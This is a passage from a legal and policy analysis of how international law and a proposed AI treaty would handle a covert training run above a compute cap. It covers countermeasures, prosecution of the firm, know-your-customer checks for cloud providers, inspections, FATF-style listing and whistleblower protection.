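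A government that secretly welcomed the training run may face only a declaration that it was careless and a demand for better rules. It can tolerate that if its firm still has a hidden copy of the model. This seems to be the biggest weakness in relying on the duty to prevent, although accusers will usually have little else to rely on.

### Who may respond

Under Article 42, a state counts as injured if the responsible state owed the obligation to it individually, or owed it to a group and the breach specially affected that state. Every member of the group counts as injured if the breach is "of such a character as radically to change the position" of them all. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, because each party holds back on condition that the others do. A compute cap works the same way, so every party could plausibly claim to be injured by a large covert run. The argument is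 weaker for a late report or an undeclared cluster of 20 chips, which would hardly change anyone's position.

When an obligation protects a collective interest of a group of states, Article 48 lets members other than the injured state respond to a breach. They can demand that the breach stop, ask for assurances that it won't happen again, and claim reparation for the injured state or for those the obligation protects, but they can't claim compensation for themselves. The *Wimbledon* case (1923) concerned a ship that Germany had kept out of the Kiel Canal. France won damages because a French company had borne the loss, while Japan, which had no stake in the voyage, asked only for a declaration. Lawyers still disagree about whether an uninjured state can claim compensation on an injured state's behalf, according to Oyarzábal.

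Either kind of state must first give notice of its claim. An injured state that knows of a covert training run and does nothing for long enough may lose its claim. A government that keeps quiet to protect an intelligence source runs this risk.

### What countermeasures allow

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, not involving force, that an injured state takes to press the state that wronged it to meet its obligations. An example is banning that state's airlines in breach of an aviation treaty. Unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid, are not countermeasures and require no proof of a breach. A government that is only 40% sure that A directed the training run should limit itself to such acts, because it would be breaking the law itself if it took countermeasures and the accusation was mistaken.

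Articles 49 to 53 set these limits:

- The measure may target only the responsible state, and only to make it comply, not to punish it.
- It must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It must be proportionate, and must respect basic human rights and the protection of diplomats.
- The injured state must first demand compliance, announce the measure and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps, such as freezing assets, before the announcement.
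- It must suspend the measure if the breach has stopped and a court with binding powers has the case, as long as the other side takes part in good faith.

Proportionality is a matter of judgment. In 1978 France refused to let Pan Am switch to a smaller aircraft in London on flights to Paris, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's service to Los Angeles. Arbitrators accepted the suspension, partly because a principle was at stake as well as money. The International Court of Justice was stricter in 1997, when it ruled that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was a disproportionate response to Hungary's abandonment of a joint dam project. Measures that would be proportionate to a deliberate state programme are probably excessive if A was only careless.

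Training a large model of their own is the response rivals would find most tempting, but it is not a lawful countermeasure, because they owe compliance with the cap to every party, not only to A, and nobody can reliably undo a finished model. Under the law of treaties, however, any party may suspend the treaty altogether if a material breach radically changes every party's position. This would be worse than most countermeasures, because one firm's training run could release every party from the treaty.

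It is disputed whether states that are not directly injured may take countermeasures. Article 54 leaves the question open by preserving their right to take "lawful measures". Governments have acted as if they had such a right. In 1998, for example, Britain responded to the Kosovo crisis by banning Yugoslav flights without the year's notice that its aviation agreement required. Dawidowicz (2017), in *Third-Party Countermeasures in State Practice*, argues that by 2001 there were already far more instances than the International Law Commission had identified. Hofer (2025), in *Third-Party Countermeasures*, replies that the practice is ambiguous and that evidence is needed that states believed the law permitted it. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) found insufficient evidence of a right so far, but growing support since Russia's full-scale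 invasion of Ukraine.

Hofer's caution seems right, since governments often impose sanctions without stating a legal basis. The dispute may matter less for a compute cap, because if every party is injured, none of them needs the disputed right.

### The draft treaty's measures

Article XI of Scher and colleagues' proposal lets the Executive Council respond to a violation by requiring extra monitoring or restrictions, requiring the state to give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions, or recommending Protective Actions. General law probably doesn't provide the power to make a state give up hardware, but using that power could penalise the wrong party. The chips in the example belong to a data-centre company in C, which may have known nothing about the run and would lose far more than the firm paid in rent.

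Under Article XII, states should try milder measures before Protective Actions, except in emergencies. The article lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that then uses sabotage, seizure or a strike must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. The action must end if the coalition certifies that the activity has stopped, or if the other side verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips. A could therefore remove the grounds for an attack by stopping the training run and letting inspectors confirm that it has stopped.

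The article's legal case is weakest on the use of force. Article 50 of the 2001 Articles rules out forcible countermeasures, so a strike needs either Security Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence. The training run in the article's example would hardly support such a claim.

### Punishing the firm and its managers

The draft treaty binds states, so the firm's punishment has to come from national law. Article IX requires each party to penalise banned research severely enough to deter it, and the drafters' notes cite the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Like the draft's other research rules, this requirement doesn't expressly cover a training run that merely exceeds the cap.

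| Measure | Who can take it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecuting the company | A, B or C, under its own criminal law | The subsidiary may have no assets |
| Prosecuting managers | Mainly A, where they live | Many states don't extradite their citizens |
| Forfeiting the model and profits | States where the servers and accounts are | Hidden copies |
| Withdrawing licences | A and C | There must be a licence to withdraw |
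| Cutting off chips | States that make or export them | The firm can rent through another shell company |
| Freezing assets and banning travel | Any state, without a conviction | Little effect on people with nothing abroad |

Forfeiture deserves more attention than fines. Suppose the model would earn the firm $50 million after the $14 million rent, and the chance of conviction is 40%. If a convicted firm keeps the model, the fine must exceed $125 million before the firm would expect to lose money on the run. If it forfeits the model, a fine above $61 million is enough. There is a national precedent for taking the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-app company, delete models it had built with users' photos.

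Sanctions on individuals are quicker than trials but more likely to target the wrong person. They make most sense for managers who have refused to answer questions, and governments should lift them if a proper court clears the manager.

### Real prosecutions and shows

The home state has the witnesses, the records and usually the suspects, so its refusal to prosecute can protect a firm almost completely. Other states can still prosecute managers who travel, perhaps including the fugitives in the American chip cases. They can also sue the home state if a treaty obliges it to act. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Senegal had breached the Convention against Torture by not prosecuting or extraditing Hissène Habré, Chad's former president. Belgium could bring the case simply because it was a party to the convention. Senegal's duty came from an explicit clause. Without such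 a clause, an accuser has to argue that the duty to enforce the cap includes punishing violators.

A genuine prosecution meets A's duty to pursue offenders and is some evidence that A did not order the run. But it doesn't excuse earlier neglect, so a government that ignored a warning for seven weeks remains in breach however harshly it treats the firm afterwards.

The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court has a useful test for sham proceedings, which is whether the state meant to shield the suspect, delayed without good reason, or lacked independence. For a training run, an assessor should look at whom A charges. Charging a local director who signed papers for a fee, instead of the managers who chose the size of the run, would suggest a sham. Charging the engineer who exposed the run would be worse, because the draft treaty treats retaliation against whistleblowers as a violation.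 A quick pardon like Khan's, or a conviction after which the firm keeps the model, also suggests a sham.

The best sign of good faith is an open trial in which the defendants can say that officials gave them orders, because a government that had given such orders would be taking a serious risk by allowing it. Some secrecy is legitimate, since the evidence may include details of how to train the model. An acquittal by an independent court doesn't make the trial a sham either. But if A closes the whole trial and refuses to let the treaty's inspectors question the defendants, the verdict should count for very little in A's defence.

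### The outcome for A, B, C and the firm

So far, nobody has shown that A directed the run. The table is based on an assumed treaty duty to take appropriate measures against such runs, including those that a party's firms carry out abroad.

| | Likely finding | What it should do now | What others may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Neglect, if it required no reports of training abroad | Secure copies of the model, open the loan file, prosecute the managers | Demand these steps, then take countermeasures in proportion to the neglect |
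| State B | Probably no breach | Hand over the ownership records and act against the subsidiary | Lawful pressure only |
| State C | Neglect, unless it can show a plan for inspections and an unanswered request for help | Stop the job, preserve the logs, declare its clusters | The same as for A, plus a council order to give up chips |
| The firm | An offence wherever national law bans such runs | Surrender the model and name everyone who approved it | Prosecute it, cut off its chips, sanction its managers |

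A and C are each responsible for their own failure, and neither can reduce its responsibility by blaming the other. An injured state could claim compensation from both, but no more in total than its loss, which may be little more than the cost of the investigation. Recovering the model matters far more than compensation, and A is best placed to do it because the parent company's engineers and servers are there.

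If the insider's copy of an instruction proved genuine, A would be responsible for the run itself. It would have to acknowledge the breach, give up any copy of the model held by a ministry and accept closer monitoring. Stronger countermeasures against it would also become proportionate. Prosecuting the managers would no longer help A's defence much, because they had acted on its instructions.

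## Treaty rules that would leave less room for deniability

Under the treaty texts proposed so far, a government can gain by knowing little about what its firms are training. A treaty can change that by specifying what a state has to know, which states must act and who pays for the inspectors. Most such rules have been tried in other fields, with mixed results, partly because states find it easier to pass a law than to enforce one.

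### Presuming that a state knows about large clusters

In the *Corfu Channel* case, the court would not presume that Albania knew about the mines just because it controlled the water. A treaty can create such a presumption for data centres, for example with this clause:

> A Party is presumed to know of any cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents that has run on its territory for 14 days, and of the cluster's main tenants, unless it proves that it supervised its data centres properly.

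An accuser would then have to prove only that the cluster existed and how long it ran. The state would defend itself with its declaration law, its inspection records and evidence of how it responded to warnings. It would not have to prove that it didn't know about the cluster, which is almost impossible to do.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already requires each party to register its clusters and update the register at least every 90 days. If C left a cluster out, it could blame a paperwork failure and still deny that it could have prevented the training run. The interval is also too long, since the 73-day example run would fit between two updates. The draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, but none before a new tenant takes over chips already in place. The register should therefore name each cluster's main tenants, and the state should report any new one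 within days.

A threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents seems about right. A cluster that size draws around 1.25 MW, so the local electricity company will know about it even if foreign satellites miss it. At 40% utilisation it would need 29 days to reach the cap, so a state that learns of it within 14 days still has time to ask questions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a US rule for chip factories, is a working model. As the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains, the rule presumes that certain advanced chips are for data centres and need a licence, and gives the factory three ways to show otherwise, one of which is that an approved company designed the chip. According to Morrison Foerster, in November 2026 the agency reduced the ways for designers in some countries to overcome the presumption,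 which suggests that officials had found them too easy. There is little public evidence yet on how far the presumption changed what factories do. The presumption is also easier on factories than a treaty presumption would be on states, because a factory in doubt can refuse an order.

The clause could place blame on a state that a firm had deceived, so it should cover only the cluster and its tenants, not the training run, which nobody can see from outside the building. An honest government with poor records will still sometimes be blamed. That seems acceptable, because the records are cheap to keep and nobody else has them. The presumption would also remove most of the saving that made neglect cheaper in the earlier cost example.

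### Duties for all three states at once

If a treaty does not say which state must act, the firm's home state can blame the state hosting the training, the host can blame the home state, and both can blame the state where the firm is registered. A treaty can prevent this by giving all three states duties that apply at the same time and by stating that one state's failure does not excuse another's. The simplest change to the draft by Scher and colleagues would be to extend its ban on funding, hosting and supplying prohibited research to any training above the cap, and to require each party to stop its companies and banks from funding, hosting or supplying either activity.

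The Outer Space Treaty's rule on national activities can already make several states responsible for one project. The OECD's 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials is a closer model. It requires each party to prosecute bribery committed on its territory. A party that prosecutes its nationals for other crimes committed abroad must also prosecute them for bribery committed abroad. If several parties could prosecute, they consult on which is best placed to do so. A similar rule for AI training might still go unenforced. The parties to the OECD convention passed the laws, but more than twenty years later many had never punished anyone for foreign bribery.

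Overlapping duties can also lead each state to wait for the others. The treaty should therefore give each state its own task and deadline. C would have to inspect the site within three days of a specific warning, A would have to question the parent firm in the same period, and B would have to name the subsidiary's owner. Firms would face three sets of paperwork unless they could file one report with the treaty's technical body, which would send it to all three governments.

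Host states may object that A's law reaches into their territory, although it would bind only A's own company, bank and residents. If C is a party to the treaty, it has also agreed that the training is unlawful. The objection is more serious if C has stayed out of the treaty and welcomes the business, but a cap would achieve little if firms could escape it by renting chips in such a country.

### Customer checks by chip sellers and cloud companies

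The data-centre company in C can find out who its tenant is more easily than any official can, but it has little reason to ask. For years American export law gave it no reason to. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion that export controls did not apply to providing cloud computing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the November 2026 rule now requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to check whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

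*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed borrowing a broader system from banking. A cloud company would collect proof of a large customer's incorporation and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, and check them against official registers, whose reliability depends on each country's compliance with the FATF's Recommendation 24. It would also ask what the computing is for and whether the customer plans to sublet it. It would report high-risk customers to the government, and an unclear source of funds could be a sign of high risk. A cloud company can also cut a customer off, which a chip seller cannot do after delivery.

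The company could apply a threshold without reading anyone's code, because it already counts chip-hours for billing and can convert them into an estimate of FLOP. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the threshold were the treaty's cap, the example run would set off the first warning on day 4 and the second on day 6, before passing the cap on day 8.

Egan and Heim's threshold would be too high for this treaty. They suggest starting at the computation used for models such as GPT-4, which on Belfield's figure is twice the example run. At 40% utilisation, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP equals about 700,000 H100-hours, or $1.4 million of rent. Egan and Heim expected the burden to be light because few customers rent enough computing to train a GPT-4, but many more companies can spend $1.4 million. Some of them will only be running finished models for their own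 users, and a provider can't tell that from training by looking at the chip-hours billed. A sensible compromise would be a quick identity check from 10²² FLOP, about $14,000 of rent, and full checks for customers approaching the cap.

Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* (2026) explains how such checks could fit into international law. It concerns influence campaigns, cyber operations and surveillance rather than compute caps, but its reasoning applies to caps too. States that owe a duty of due diligence under international law would meet it partly by regulating cloud companies, which would not owe a general duty of their own. The rules would be stricter where the harm would be worse or the company has more control over the customer. A government with no such rules would find it hard to show that it had taken reasonable measures.

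Banking is good evidence that the rules do little by themselves. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice Congress later made a crime.

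A firm could split a training run in much the same way, by renting 900 chips from each of five companies. To catch this, the companies would have to compare customer lists, which competition law may restrict. A technique called private set intersection would let two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest. It would still miss a firm that used a different shell company for each lease, unless both companies had traced the shell companies to the same beneficial owner.

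Customers also pay for privacy, and some cloud services are designed so that the provider can't see their data. Egan and Heim answer that the scheme needs only identities, chip types, network layouts and hours of use. Limiting the data in this way resolves most of the objection about commercial secrecy, but the provider then can't easily verify what a customer says it is doing. Cost is a smaller problem. Financial companies spent an estimated $274 billion worldwide on financial-crime compliance in 2022, but they check vast numbers of ordinary customers, and far fewer companies rent thousands of AI chips.

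### A minimum number of inspectors, and outsiders to check them

A state can adopt all these rules without employing anyone to apply them, so a treaty could set a minimum inspection rate, such as a visit every 30 days to each site with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. If C has ten such sites, it needs about 120 visits a year. C has only two inspectors, and at 45 visits a year per pair, it would need six. At an assumed $100,000 per inspector, six would cost $600,000, less than a 1% levy on the example cluster's rent would raise. Scher and colleagues mention a much stricter precedent, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

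Somebody must then check that the visits are real. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has made audits of its member states compulsory since 2016. Auditors visit each state about every seven years and examine its work as a flag, port and coastal state. The state then files a plan to correct any failings. The organisation circulates the lessons in summaries that don't name the states. Anonymity probably makes governments more willing to accept the audits, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a particular flag state has improved. The scheme doesn't audit states in their role as home to shipowners, so an AI treaty that copied it would have to add A.

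The FATF is more public. Lawfare describes it as a 65-person body in Paris with an outsized influence on how money moves around the world. According to Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), reviewers rate each country on the FATF's 40 recommendations and on 11 outcomes that measure whether its system works in practice. They then check progress over the next three years. Countries with serious failings go on a "grey list" for increased monitoring or on the harsher blacklist.

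The separate rating for results is the feature most worth copying, because a state that had exemplary laws but didn't enforce them would fail it. For AI, reviewers could use the method of the researchers who emailed thousands of firms to ask for anonymous companies. If the treaty allowed it, reviewers could try to rent 4,000 chips through a shell company and see whether anyone asked who owned the company.

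### Whether public lists change behaviour

In *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse argues that the FATF's lists work through the market. Banks around the world move business away from a listed country, and that country's banks, which suffer as a result, press their government for new laws. Morse argues that this deeply improves compliance.

Several studies did find that listing costs a country money. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* collects their estimates. One study found that payments into a listed country fell by up to 10%, though payments out did not. Another found that cross-border bank liabilities fell by about 16%, and a third found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

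These figures may overstate the effect of greylisting, because a country with weak institutions could be losing investors anyway. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) found significant negative correlations, mainly between 2008 and 2015, but warned against treating them as proof of an effect. Some later correlations were positive. The study suggests that a change in the list may explain this, since from 2016 the FATF added only countries that had committed to reform.

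Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, challenged the market explanation by re-examining the statistical models behind it. With a fuller record of listings, the correlation between listing and cross-border bank liabilities is no longer statistically significant, and there is none with portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid either. One likely reason is that banks have better information. They buy risk profiles of individual clients from specialist companies, and the FATF's lists are only two of the dozens they are supposed to consult.

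Governments may therefore change their laws because they expect to be punished, whether or not the punishment comes. That is still useful, but it mostly produces laws rather than compliance. States sign up to the FATF's standards and then fail to make sure that banks follow them. Many firms in the shell-company experiment also ignored the international standards.

On balance, the studies support publishing a list but not relying on investors to enforce it. An AI treaty could impose a more direct penalty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, sales of AI chips to parties have a presumption of approval, and a listed state could lose that presumption until it passed a new review. There are few chip makers, and they could not replace the treaty's list with their own.

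Powerful states might never appear on such a list. The draft gives the United States and China a veto over the technical body's decisions, so listing should follow automatically from the reviewers' scores. Both governments would resist automatic listing and might accept it only with a right of appeal. A list that covered only small countries would still help somewhat against flags of convenience, but poorer states would be right to call it unfair.

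### Protection for insiders

Only a few people would know that a ministry had ordered a training run, so the treaty has to make it safe for them to report it. Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or its safeguards protects an informant whose own government retaliates.

On paper, the draft protects employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials, as well as their families. It bans dismissal, harassment, prosecution and other retaliation, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would prevent a report, and requires anonymous reporting channels. Parties must also offer asylum and travel documents. The drafters cite US precedents, including a 1949 law that let up to 100 defectors a year settle in the country with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Such people can provide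 valuable information. Western governments, for example, learned the true size of Biopreparat from a defector.

The draft treaty cancels contracts that forbid disclosure, but it doesn't mention state-secrets laws. If an official in A reported a secret order, A could prosecute him under such a law and call it ordinary law enforcement rather than retaliation. The treaty should say that a good-faith report to its technical body is a defence to such a charge. Its wording on asylum should also be clearer. The drafters think the 1951 Refugee Convention may need a supplement to ensure that AI whistleblowers qualify.

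Governments will say that protecting informants encourages officials to betray them, and that objection is fair if informants can hand over anything they like. The draft protects reports of treaty violations and of "other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction". The second category is too vague for a rule that overrides secrecy. Protection should cover only evidence of a violation and whatever is necessary to verify it, and only when informants use the treaty's channels. Few people would ever need asylum, so the direct cost is small.

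This rule will work worst in the states that most need it, because a government that has secretly ordered a training run is unlikely to respect the rights of people who inform on it, and someone whose family can't leave the country may stay silent. Still, the chance that one of five people will talk gives an official a reason not to order the run.

### Money and inspectors for poorer states

A poor host state can't be expected to run a large inspectorate, and a treaty that ignored this would make it hard to tell poverty from deliberate neglect. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the members of the Executive Council fund the central budget, but the draft does not say that this money can pay for national inspectors. A separate fund should pay for them, and the technical body should keep a pool of inspectors to lend.

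The best precedent is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Since 1991, richer parties have used the fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. Those countries had largely stopped using CFCs by 2010, though cheaper substitutes also helped. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent closer to arms control, the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped former Soviet weapons scientists stay in peaceful work.

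The cost would be modest. If 20 states each needed six inspectors paid $100,000 a year, and training and equipment doubled the cost, the fund would spend $24 million a year, about a sixth of the price of the servers in the example cluster.

Payers may fear that a government will take the money without having the sites inspected, so the fund should pay only for completed visits. Recipients may fear that American or Chinese inspectors are spies. They should be able to choose inspectors from other countries, but a government that refuses all inspectors should not be able to claim that it couldn't afford inspections. If the fund is empty when C asks for help, C has a valid defence, which gives richer parties a reason to keep paying.

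### Sovereignty and surveillance

Together these rules would give governments a record of which companies rent large amounts of computing, who owns them and what they say they are doing. A government could use it to favour its own firms or put pressure on a critic. Scher and colleagues reply that allowing a few people to control superintelligence would endanger freedom far more, and that narrow powers, shared control and transparency can limit abuse. The first point will not convince people who doubt that superintelligence is close. The second is sound if the treaty sets actual limits. It should require that every official's access to customer records be logged, that old records be deleted and that leaks be punished. Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency already face criminal penalties for disclosing secrets.

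The draft also allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. States would probably not sign without this. But a ministry could hide a firm's training run by moving it into such a site, so the exemption should not cover private tenants.

### The example case under all six rules

Suppose A, B and C are parties to the treaty and all the rules are in force. Before signing the lease, the data-centre company learns that the firm in A owns the subsidiary and that a state-owned bank is paying. It tells C, which tells A and B. The firm claims it will run a customer-service chatbot.

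On day 4 the company warns the firm that it has used half of its allowance, and on day 6 that it has used 80%. The firm repeats its story. If an inspector from C first reads the logs on day 10, the run has reached about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the cap but only 14% of what the firm had planned. To prevent the breach, the company would have to suspend the job at the cap until an inspector cleared it. A suspension could take an honest chatbot company's service offline for days, so such customers should be able to get clearance in advance.

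| Denial | What the state would have to show | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| C: "We did not know about the cluster" | Proper oversight of its data centres | Rarely, for a 5 MW site |
| C: "We had only two inspectors" | A request for help that nobody answered | Only with that proof |
| C: "The tenant told us it was a chatbot" | A prompt visit and a check of the logs | Yes, if the firm fooled a competent inspector |
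| B: "We only registered the company" | A verified owner and quick answers to inquiries | Yes, with those records |
| A: "It happened abroad" | Nothing could support this | No |
| A: "The firm hid it from us" | Reporting rules, and action on C's information | Yes, if A followed up |
| A: "We did not order it" | Nothing, unless the accuser has evidence of an order | Yes, unless an insider or a document contradicts it |

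A could still deny giving a secret order, because the rules deal mainly with what a state knew and did about its firms. Apart from the protection for insiders, they would add little evidence of such an order. But the denial would be less useful to A, because A would have had the names of the lender and the parent company from the start and would be responsible for ignoring them.

If C stays out of the treaty, most of the case against C disappears, and so do the inspections and the cloud company's duties. Chip sellers in party states would still have to check who was buying, and A would still have to supervise its firm and its bank. A could truthfully say that nobody in C had told it about the cluster, and the question would be whether A had required the firm itself to report the training run.
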